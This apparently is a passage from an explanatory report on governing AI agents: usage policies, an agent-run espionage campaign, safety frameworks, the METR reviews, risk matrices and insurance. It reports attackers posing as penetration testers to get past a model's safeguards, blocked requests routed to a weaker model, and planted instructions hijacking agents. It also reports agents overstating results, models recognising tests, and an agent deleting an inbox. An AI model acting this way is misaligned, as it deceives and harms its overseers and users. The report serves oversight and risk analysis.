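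Developers then extended these policies to agents. Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* (2025) announced a new section on hacking, partly because agentic tools created a potential for "scaled abuse". Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the next revision, which took effect on 12 November 2026 and added examples for longer and more independent work. The policy makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists a separate policy for business agents.

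Most of the examples in Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* could come from a social network's rulebook. They include using agents for click farming, mass-reporting a person, running extra accounts to evade detection, and "coordinated inauthentic behavior", a term Facebook popularised in 2018 for networks of accounts that hide who runs them. The agent would do most of these things on somebody else's platform. The developer can see the operator's instructions and the social network can see how the resulting accounts behave, but neither can see both.

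Other parts of Anthropic's policy have little precedent in social media. Security researchers can apply for looser restrictions, since the same request may come from someone testing their own network or someone attacking another's. If a model controls dangerous equipment, the equipment or a separate controller must enforce limits on variables such as speed or dose, whatever the model requests. That requirement is closer to Singapore's preference for limits in ordinary software than to a code of conduct for users.

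Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do, came to AI mainly from military exercises and computer security. It complements platforms' trust-and-safety routine because it lets a developer study abuse before release, as in the contests where participants hijacked agents. The developer can then use the successful attacks to train its classifiers.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by agents

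The routine was applied to agents in a case from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company attributes to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate agents. The operators told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings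 and approving the break-in. The agents overstated some of their findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check the results.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the group carried out several operations a second, far too fast for a person typing requests. The company does not say which signal led to the detection or how long the campaign had been running by then. Over the next ten days, its investigators banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems that would give earlier warning.

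A platform investigator would recognise nearly all of this, from the unusual activity to the bans and the public report. But the response came too late for the organisations that had already lost data, because closing an attacker's account does not recover a stolen database. Removing a post, by contrast, still stops more people from seeing it on that platform.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

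Each job in the campaign looked legitimate on its own, so a moderator who read the requests one at a time, like posts, could easily have approved them all. The developer can do better by adding up weak signals across an account. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of an ordinary programmer's requests and 6% of an attacker's. One flag is weak evidence, but over 1,000 requests the programmer would collect about 20 flags and the attacker about 60. If the requests are independent, the programmer would almost never reach 40.

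An attacker can weaken this method by spreading the 1,000 requests over 50 accounts, 20 from each. About 71% of the attacker's accounts would then receive at least one flag (1 − 0.94²⁰), but so would about 33% of ordinary accounts that made 20 requests (1 − 0.98²⁰). The developer would first have to link the attacker's accounts through payment details, timing or similar wording, as platforms have done for years with networks of fake profiles.

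Even a complete record may not show whether requests are malicious. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their own networks, and a tester's requests can look much like a criminal's from beginning to end. The difference is that the tester has the network owner's permission, which the record doesn't show. The spies exploited this by posing as testers. A developer can check testers' credentials in advance, as Anthropic does with its verification programme, but this delays honest researchers who have not yet applied.

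### Stolen accounts and victims without accounts

Account bans also work only when the account holder is the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, from state services to lone individuals. Several of these attackers used stolen API keys, the secret codes that give a customer's software access to a model. One French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, switching between keys so that the activity blended in with the legitimate owners' traffic.

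Banning the owner of a stolen key would punish a customer whose only fault may have been leaving the key in public code. The developer can instead cancel the key and issue a new one, but it must first notice that two parties are using the old key. Tying each key to a second secret, one of the identity measures NIST lists, would help unless the thief could copy that secret too.

The speed of attacks is a further difficulty. In another case from the 2026 report, criminals collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. A ten-day investigation like the one in 2025 would be far too slow to prevent such a theft.

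An organisation attacked by an agent may have no dealings with the agent's developer. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), published under the EU's main law on online platforms, describes a system that combines proactive detection with reports from users. A buyer who sees a counterfeit handbag can report the listing, but a company that sees strange traffic on its network may not know that an agent is producing it, much less which developer to contact. The developer therefore has to rely more on its own monitoring.

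A customer stopped by one developer can also turn to another. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes researchers who wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to make it spread more easily or evade immune defences. Claude blocked the most sensitive requests, and the researchers' platform sent those requests to a rival model with weaker safeguards.

Platforms face the same problem when users move to a less strict site. They handle it well for some material, such as known images of child sexual abuse, by sharing hashes of the images so that one company's discovery helps the others. AI developers also use this method. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, and that 84% of them came from hash matches.

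Hashes can identify a known image because the image stays the same. Developers can share the internet addresses and malware that an attacker's agents used, but the attacker can change both. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product recognised it.

### What the published figures show

Anthropic publishes ban and appeal figures every six months. The table sets those in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) beside the most recent ones.

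| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 4% | 11% |

The higher share of reversals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or got better at correcting them. The figures also don't give an error rate for all bans, because Anthropic received only about one appeal for every 29 bans in the later period. Those who did not appeal probably include innocent people who gave up and spammers who opened another account.

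Outsiders can learn even less about agents from the ban totals. Anthropic bans accounts for many reasons, including opening one in an unsupported location, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched real attacks to a database of the tactics and techniques that cyberattackers use, but the ban totals have no such breakdown. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, so even a serious campaign by agents would not noticeably change the total. Outsiders would learn more from the time between an agent's first harmful action and the ban, and from the number of outside victims the company warned.

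Appeals remain valuable for agents, but a mistaken ban can do more damage than on social media, where it stops a person from posting for a while. If a developer mistakes forged invoices in the mailbox for the company's own fraud and suspends the account behind the invoice agent, the company cannot use the agent to pay any supplier until somebody reads the appeal.

### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model

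People who see agent misuse as a continuation of platform abuse can point out that platforms stopped judging only finished pieces of content years ago. A romance scammer's messages may each look innocent, and the victim may lose the money at a bank unconnected to the platform, so investigators learned to track the people involved across accounts.

AI developers now do the same. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a self-described expert community based in Israel, a website with copied academic work, and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers two more campaigns, which used false journalists and a think tank. The developer can even have an advantage over the social network, because it may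 see the operators' plans and drafts before they publish anything. On this view, a company that invented a separate discipline for agents would lose two decades of experience with people who evade rules.

The argument is persuasive for agents that do what a malicious person wants, but it fails when an agent does harm that nobody intended. The invoice agent might pay the wrong supplier because it misread an email or obeyed instructions that an outsider had planted there. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company lost control of its own agents at least 80 times, mostly in testing rather than through customers' misuse.

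When an honest customer's agent misbehaves because of a fault in the model, the developer has to retrain or withdraw the model, and the customer has to reduce the agent's permissions or have separate software check its actions. Warning the customer doesn't deter the agent, and banning the customer leaves all the others using the same model. Making users responsible for their agents gives them a reason to be careful but not the means to correct a fault in a model they rent.

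Threat-intelligence teams look for hostile people, so their reports can't show whether misuse is a larger problem than agents exceeding their instructions. Anthropic also describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. The same monitoring could detect both problems if developers also trained it to recognise agents that exceed their instructions. Investigators could close criminals' accounts, but reports of a misbehaving model would have to reach someone with the authority to stop its release.

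## How did AI developers turn risk appetite and lines of defence into safety frameworks?

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that ties levels of dangerous capability or risk to required safeguards and explains how they decide whether to release a model. Organisations that build agents on the model usually have no part in that decision, so their own controls have to work with whatever the developer releases. Since 2022, researchers have urged developers to borrow more from ERM, including its division of duties, stated risk appetite and indicators.

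### Three lines in an AI laboratory

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett applied the three lines model to companies that develop AI. Research and product teams would form the first line, specialists in areas such as risk management and law the second, and internal auditors the third. If a laboratory wanted its new model to use customers' email and payment tools, the product team would test the model and be responsible for the risk, a risk team would question the tests, and an auditor would later check that managers had dealt with the objections.

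Schuett argued that this arrangement could reveal risks that no team was covering and help directors oversee management. His case relies more on practice in other industries than on measured results. The three lines model is designed to protect an organisation's own objectives, but Schuett was concerned with harm to society. A laboratory that cares mainly about beating its competitors could run all three lines well and still endanger the public. Its board would have to make public safety an objective before auditors could hold anyone to it.

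### How much risk is too much

A company that has divided up the duties must still decide how much risk to accept. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler and colleagues compared two ways to set this limit. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without expert help. A risk threshold sets how likely a given amount of harm is allowed to become. For example, a developer might decide that its agent must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

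An agent that can break into networks crosses the same capability threshold whether its developer offers it to fifty vetted security firms or to the public, but the public release is far riskier. A risk threshold accounts for that difference. To apply one, the developer must estimate how many criminals would use the agent, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, and those estimates are much less reliable than a test score.

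Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. If risk estimates became more reliable, companies could use them more directly. They also argued that regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

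### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed a more detailed method in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). Their risk register, like the one for the invoice clerk, lists an owner, inherent and residual risk, and KRIs for each entry. They added key control indicators (KCIs), which measure how well the safeguards work. KCIs can cover containment (keeping the model from thieves and unauthorised staff), deployment (limiting what users can do with it) and assurance (evidence that the model itself behaves safely).

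The developer turns its risk tolerance into a rule that if the key risk indicator (KRI) passes X, the key control indicator (KCI) must reach Y. It chooses Y so that the remaining risk stays within the tolerance. If its safeguards fall short of Y, it holds the model back until they improve.

An example with invented figures shows how a developer might choose the numbers. Suppose it expects criminals to use its agent in 1,000 attempted break-ins a year and will tolerate no more than 20 successes. Its KRI, *k*, is the share of test networks that the agent can break into without help. Its KCI, *c*, is the share of attacks that its safeguards stop. If the tests are a good guide to real networks, then:

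expected break-ins = 1,000 × *k* × (1 − *c*)

The developer can then set a requirement for each range of *k*, strict enough for the top of the range.

| KRI: test networks the agent breaks into | KCI: attacks the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 2% or fewer | No requirement |
| More than 2%, up to 10% | 80% |
| More than 10%, up to 40% | 95% |
| More than 40% | 98% |

If a new model breaks into 60% of the test networks and the safeguards stop 95% of attacks, the developer should expect 30 break-ins a year, so it must delay the release. Once the safeguards stop 98%, the expected number falls to 12.

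The calculation depends heavily on the estimate of 1,000 attempts. If criminals made 3,000, the developer should expect 36 break-ins, even though neither indicator would change. Safeguards that stop 98% of known attacks may stop a much smaller share of new ones.

The developer has to measure the safeguards in use as well as in tests. If a fault switched them off for one month, the expected number of break-ins would rise from 12 to about 61, with 50 of them in that month. Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 and downgraded its assessment from February. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A simple KCI, such as the share of traffic that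 passes through the classifiers, could have revealed it much sooner.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI adopted

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came close to an if-then rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company defined capability levels with required safeguards and committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but set no numerical limit.

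Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026. It argued that the danger depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that paused alone might let less careful ones set the pace. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to follow alone. Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. Semafor described the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the new policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, so the old promise was less binding than many people assumed.

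OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It has two levels of capability, High and Critical. The table compares the two companies' current rules for AI that speeds up AI research. Both treat this speedup as a danger because safeguards might not keep up.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
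|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI contributes substantially to a doubling of the pace of progress | High: the model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Critical: it could do all AI research by itself, or progress runs at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Safeguards | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and stronger internal attacks on the company's own safeguards | High: strong security controls. Critical: stop development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
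| Decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on risks from competitors | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
| Outside check | At least one external reviewer if a risk report covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions; the Trust can request a review at other times | Outside experts test capabilities or safeguards when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |

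OpenAI's Critical threshold allows much more acceleration than Anthropic's, but reaching it requires a stricter response. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Both companies tie capabilities to safeguards, but neither sets a numerical limit on the risk that may remain once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this commitment is weak because the company generally does not state how much assurance its safeguards must provide. Anthropic has a measurable target for one of its own tests. Its internal team should find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier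 Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this target for its biological-weapons classifiers in October 2026. The result shows that Anthropic has become better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards, but it does not show how many remain.

Independent audit is the least developed of Schuett's three lines of defence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees and interprets the policy and approves decisions under it, so the officer cannot also audit it independently. The company commissions an outside review about once a year, but only to check whether it followed its own procedures.

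OpenAI faced a different difficulty in August 2026, when it had to apply a threshold before it was sure of a model's abilities. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It reached that conclusion after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. A developer in this position may delay a harmless model if it acts at once, or respond too late to a dangerous one if it waits for proof.

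### Risk acceptance under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. Those who sign must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and define measurable tiers for each serious risk. They must base the tiers on capabilities, and may add estimates of risk or other measures. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached.

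Signatories must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their tests and for safeguards that may fail. They may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess it again. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached.

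The Code therefore requires developers to justify a limit but does not specify how much risk to accept. This resembles the compromise that Koessler and colleagues proposed, except that the Code does not require a numerical risk threshold. It also draws on the three lines model by requiring signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI. Those practices are still based on the Preparedness Framework.

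### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic applied its threshold for AI-accelerated progress in November 2026. The threshold is met if models could replace the company's research staff or if progress speeds up enough. The second test requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the progress it would otherwise make, and twice the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

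Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples its computing power and triples the efficiency of its methods each year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. A company could double its researchers' productivity without doubling its pace, because twice the work does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

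Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July revision excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The company and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, then published a series of assessments. The table draws on METR's reviews and on *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compares the company's risk report with its securities filings.

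| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report | Leading indicators point to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Anthropic's securities filing | The company may not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment to the filing | This has already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
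| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Catastrophic risk was low, but the models of 15 July may already have crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic does not consider that this model meets the threshold, but is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the filing | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

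The last two positions are compatible, because Anthropic was judging one model on 9 November and the expected course of its research on 10 November. The August report is harder to defend. METR had access to the private version and, according to Zinner, calculated from its figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but a reader could easily have thought the figure was well below 2.

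In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's broader study reached a central estimate of about 2 for the recent acceleration, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That range was too wide for anyone to say confidently whether the true figure was above or below 2.

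Anthropic had good reason to include expectations in its test. Benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have built and tested the resulting models, so a company that waits for benchmark results will strengthen its safeguards late. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

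The practical consequences are also unclear. Anthropic's policy does not require it to stop development at this threshold, and the company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. The policy requires external review of a heavily redacted risk report if it covers "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming any model that has crossed it, so it could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. The policy would be clearer if the safeguards took effect when the company declared the threshold met.

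### How much independence METR had

METR had already challenged Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the company's February report (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR based its own conclusion partly on evidence that emerged after the model's release. It also criticised the company for overlooking the danger of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research, an issue that became central six months later.

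The terms of METR's work have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review of the August report, disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing. For the study of acceleration, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable when the danger is rapid progress itself, but the redactions mean the public must largely take METR's word for its conclusions.

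METR's challenge was weaker than the "effective challenge" that bank supervisors expect, because METR could not make Anthropic change its assessment. It may still have influenced the company, but the dates don't show whether it did. Five days after METR published its criticism, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it had warned investors three days before publication that it might soon do so. Anthropic probably also knew the findings in advance, since it had the right to redact METR's work.

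Anthropic has since promised evaluators more access. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. He also proposed legislation that would require such evaluators, risk assessments and outside audits, and would set speed limits on AI that improves itself. A legal requirement would matter most when a company and its evaluator disagree, because a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can change the terms of their access.

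### Limits on risk or limits on capability

Supporters of quantified limits want developers to state how much danger they are asking the public to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that each company define the maximum risk it will accept and use KRIs and KCIs to stay within it. Some possible harms are irreversible, so society may have little chance to learn from mistakes and tighten the rules later. A stated limit would also let outsiders compare companies and argue that a limit is too high.

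Those who prefer capability thresholds reply that a precise limit has little use if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Developers can test whether an agent breaks into a network, but they have to guess how many criminals will try to use it for that. Anthropic has also found that detailed rules go out of date. In 2024 it abandoned a fixed safety margin between its models and its thresholds because the science of testing was too immature to justify one. It now prefers developers to make a strong argument for safety instead of following a list of controls written years in advance.

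Events in 2026 weaken the claim that capabilities are comparatively easy to measure. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had reached its earlier threshold for AI research. By August, according to ai.rud.is, models scored too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests for the tests to reveal further improvement. But a risk limit would not have made the decision easier, because Anthropic would still have had to estimate how much its research had accelerated, and then how much that acceleration raised the chance of a catastrophe.

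A company can decide in advance how to treat uncertainty, whichever kind of limit it uses. If Anthropic's rule had been to act when the top of a credible range passed 2, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would have required it to act. If the rule had been to act when the best estimate passed 2, the decision would have depended on the small gap between the estimate of 1.97 and the threshold.

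## Can an agent's risk be estimated the way the old methods require?

METR could only estimate that Anthropic's research had accelerated by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. A company has a similar problem on a smaller scale when it enters an agent in its risk register. It calculates the expected loss by multiplying the likelihood of each harmful event by its impact. It could estimate both for an invoice clerk from years of payment records, but it has no such records for an agent it installed last month.

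### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

Many organisations lack good enough figures for likelihood and impact to multiply them, so they use a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Each cell has a colour. According to an article in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, green usually means a risk is acceptable, yellow that it needs monitoring and perhaps reduction, and red that it is unacceptable until somebody reduces it. A matrix is quick to fill in and gives people from different departments a common picture to discuss.

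In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox proved that a matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order even if both are in the correct cells. Suppose the imaginary company divides likelihood at 50% a year and impact at $50,000. A risk is green if it is low on both counts, yellow if it is high on one, and red if it is high on both.

| Risk | Likelihood in a year | Impact | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
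| The agent pays a forged invoice | 45% | $45,000 | Green | $20,250 |
| The agent pays a genuine invoice twice | 60% | $10,000 | Yellow | $6,000 |

The company would deal with the double payment first, although the forged invoice has more than three times the expected loss.

No choice of dividing lines removes the problem entirely. As Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains, combinations of likelihood and impact with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve. The cells have horizontal and vertical sides, so the curve must cut through some of them. If a red cell shared a side with a green one, a curve through that side would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks would be worse than some red ones.

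A designer can avoid that error by putting yellow cells between the red and green ones. Cox set three conditions: every red risk must be greater than every green one, no gradual increase in both likelihood and impact may lead straight from green to red, and equal risks should have the same colour as far as a grid allows. Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid meets all three conditions, with the left column and bottom row green, the top right cell red and the rest yellow. This scheme can still misrank a yellow risk against a green or a red one. Most of the papers that the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* article examined had not coloured their matrices consistently.

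Matrices do worst when serious events are rare and minor ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out Cox's example, in which frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1 and are related by:

frequency = *z* − severity

Suppose *z* is 0.75 and both scales are divided at 0.5. A risk with severity 0.3 has frequency 0.45, so it is green, and the product is 0.135. A risk with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15, so it is yellow, but the product is 0.09. Every green risk on the line has a product above 0.125, and every yellow one has a product below it. The matrix therefore ranks every such pair of green and yellow risks in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

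Organisations often create this negative correlation between frequency and severity themselves, because they work hardest to make the most serious events rare. To test how much it matters, Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian data to build a matrix for 12 infections that donated blood can carry. The correlation was −0.81, but the matrix still placed the larger risks in the higher category. It misranked risks only after the researchers added four artificial ones based on a curve fitted to the data. However, the green cells held risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers recommend keeping the matrix as one input to a decision, which seems reasonable if its users also look at the underlying figures.

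These defects are older than AI and apply to clerks as much as to agents. A company with good figures can avoid them by multiplying the figures and ignoring the colours, but good figures are hard to get for agents.

### What 1,000 clean test runs can establish

Without a record of past losses, the company has to rely on tests. Suppose it runs the invoice agent 1,000 times and finds no harmful action. If the agent took a harmful action in 0.3% of runs, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%, but it cannot rule out a rate just under that.

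Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After *n* runs with no harmful action, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, so 1,000 clean runs give a limit of about 0.3%. If the company then uses the agent for 100,000 invoices a year, that rate would mean 300 harmful actions. At up to $5,000 each, the expected loss could be anywhere from nothing to $1.5 million, and the company's appetite for payment losses is $30,000. The company would need about 50,000 clean runs to lower the limit to six wrong payments a year, which at $5,000 each would just stay within that appetite. By the same rule, an auditor's clean sample of 60 payments rules out only error rates above about 5%.

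Data on other companies' losses could in principle make up for a short record, but insurers, who collect such data, have little for AI. In October, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Allianz's *AI Risk* also reports few confirmed losses, but warns that claims data may understate the risk because investigators often cannot prove that AI played a part in a cyberattack or a bad decision. In a 2026 survey by Gallagher, another broker, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-related losses.

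Even a well-publicised accident can be hard to use as data. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was difficult to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. An insurer needs that explanation to judge whether another customer's agent could fail in the same way, so more years of claims data will help only if companies also keep better logs.

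### Changes between one assessment and the next

An estimate also goes out of date. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), a professional body for actuaries, published slides describing two ways this happens to a predictive model. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example if the invoice agent starts receiving invoices from new suppliers in an unfamiliar layout. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, for instance because the company stops accepting delivery charges it used to pay.

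An agent's owner has to allow for both, and also for changes to the model, tools and instructions. OpenClaw shows how quickly tools can alter the risk. Its users could extend the agent with "skills" from an online marketplace. By February 2026 reviewers had found 341 malicious skills, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations, according to Li. Testing the agent before its user added such a skill would not have revealed the danger.

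An agent's instructions can change without its owner's knowledge. Li also describes Moltbook, a forum where agents read and act on one another's posts. Its operator left a database key exposed, and anyone who found it could rewrite the posts. An attacker could have changed what thousands of agents were reading without changing their models, tools or owners.

Frequent model updates make the rule of three harder to use. Suppose the company receives a new version of the model every month and gives each one 1,000 test runs, with no harmful actions in any of them. If it combines the year's 12,000 runs, the upper limit on the rate is 0.025%, or 25 harmful actions in 100,000 invoices. If it counts only the runs of the current version, the limit is 0.3%, or 300 in 100,000. Combining the runs is valid only if the updates did not change the rate of harmful actions, which is one of the things the company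 wanted to learn from the tests.

### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three also assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in real use. It may not, for example if the test set contains tidy invoices from invented suppliers while real invoices arrive as crooked scans with handwritten corrections. A company can reduce this difference by testing on past invoices.

Language models add a less familiar reason. Developers publish safety test results for each major model in a system card. In their 2026 cards, they report that models increasingly show signs of knowing when they are being evaluated. These signs make a good test result weaker evidence that a model would behave well at work, though they do not prove that it would behave worse there.

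More test runs cannot solve this problem. An agent might recognise every test, never misbehave in one, and take a harmful action in 1% of real runs. After 100,000 clean tests, the rule of three would give an upper limit of three harmful actions in the next 100,000 runs, but in real use there would be about 1,000. The formula accounts only for the limited number of test runs, not for the possibility that the agent behaves differently in real use.

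Insurers seem fairly confident in their customers' testing of AI. In 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters (the people who assess and price risks) at the London insurance market, surveyed its members. In 71% of responses, members thought it very or somewhat likely that policyholders tested AI under representative conditions. But the association acknowledges that insurers are far removed from their customers' use of AI and collect little data on it, so these answers are mostly opinion.

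### One model behind many agents

An insurer can normally tolerate uncertainty about a single customer because losses at different companies tend to average out. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million through an agent in a given year. The insurer should expect ten losses, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is less than 0.2%, so an insurer with $20 million available could nearly always pay.

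Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and the only danger is a fault in it that would affect every company at once. If the chance of that fault is 1% a year, each company's risk and the insurer's expected loss of $10 million are unchanged, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. Actual portfolios fall between these extremes, since companies give their agents different tools, instructions and limits. But a few developers supply the models for a large share of agents, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that this concentration could lead to correlated losses.

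Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who co-wrote the report, said the insurance industry could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder. Spreading agents across several developers' models would reduce this danger but not eliminate it, because some of the hijacking attacks in CAISI's contest worked on many models.

A single company can make the same mistake in its own risk register. It might list forty agents separately and rate each one green, without recording that they all depend on one model. A risk matrix offers no way to add up those forty ratings. ISO acknowledges in its standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, that a given number of low risks cannot be equated with a medium one.

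### What insurers exclude

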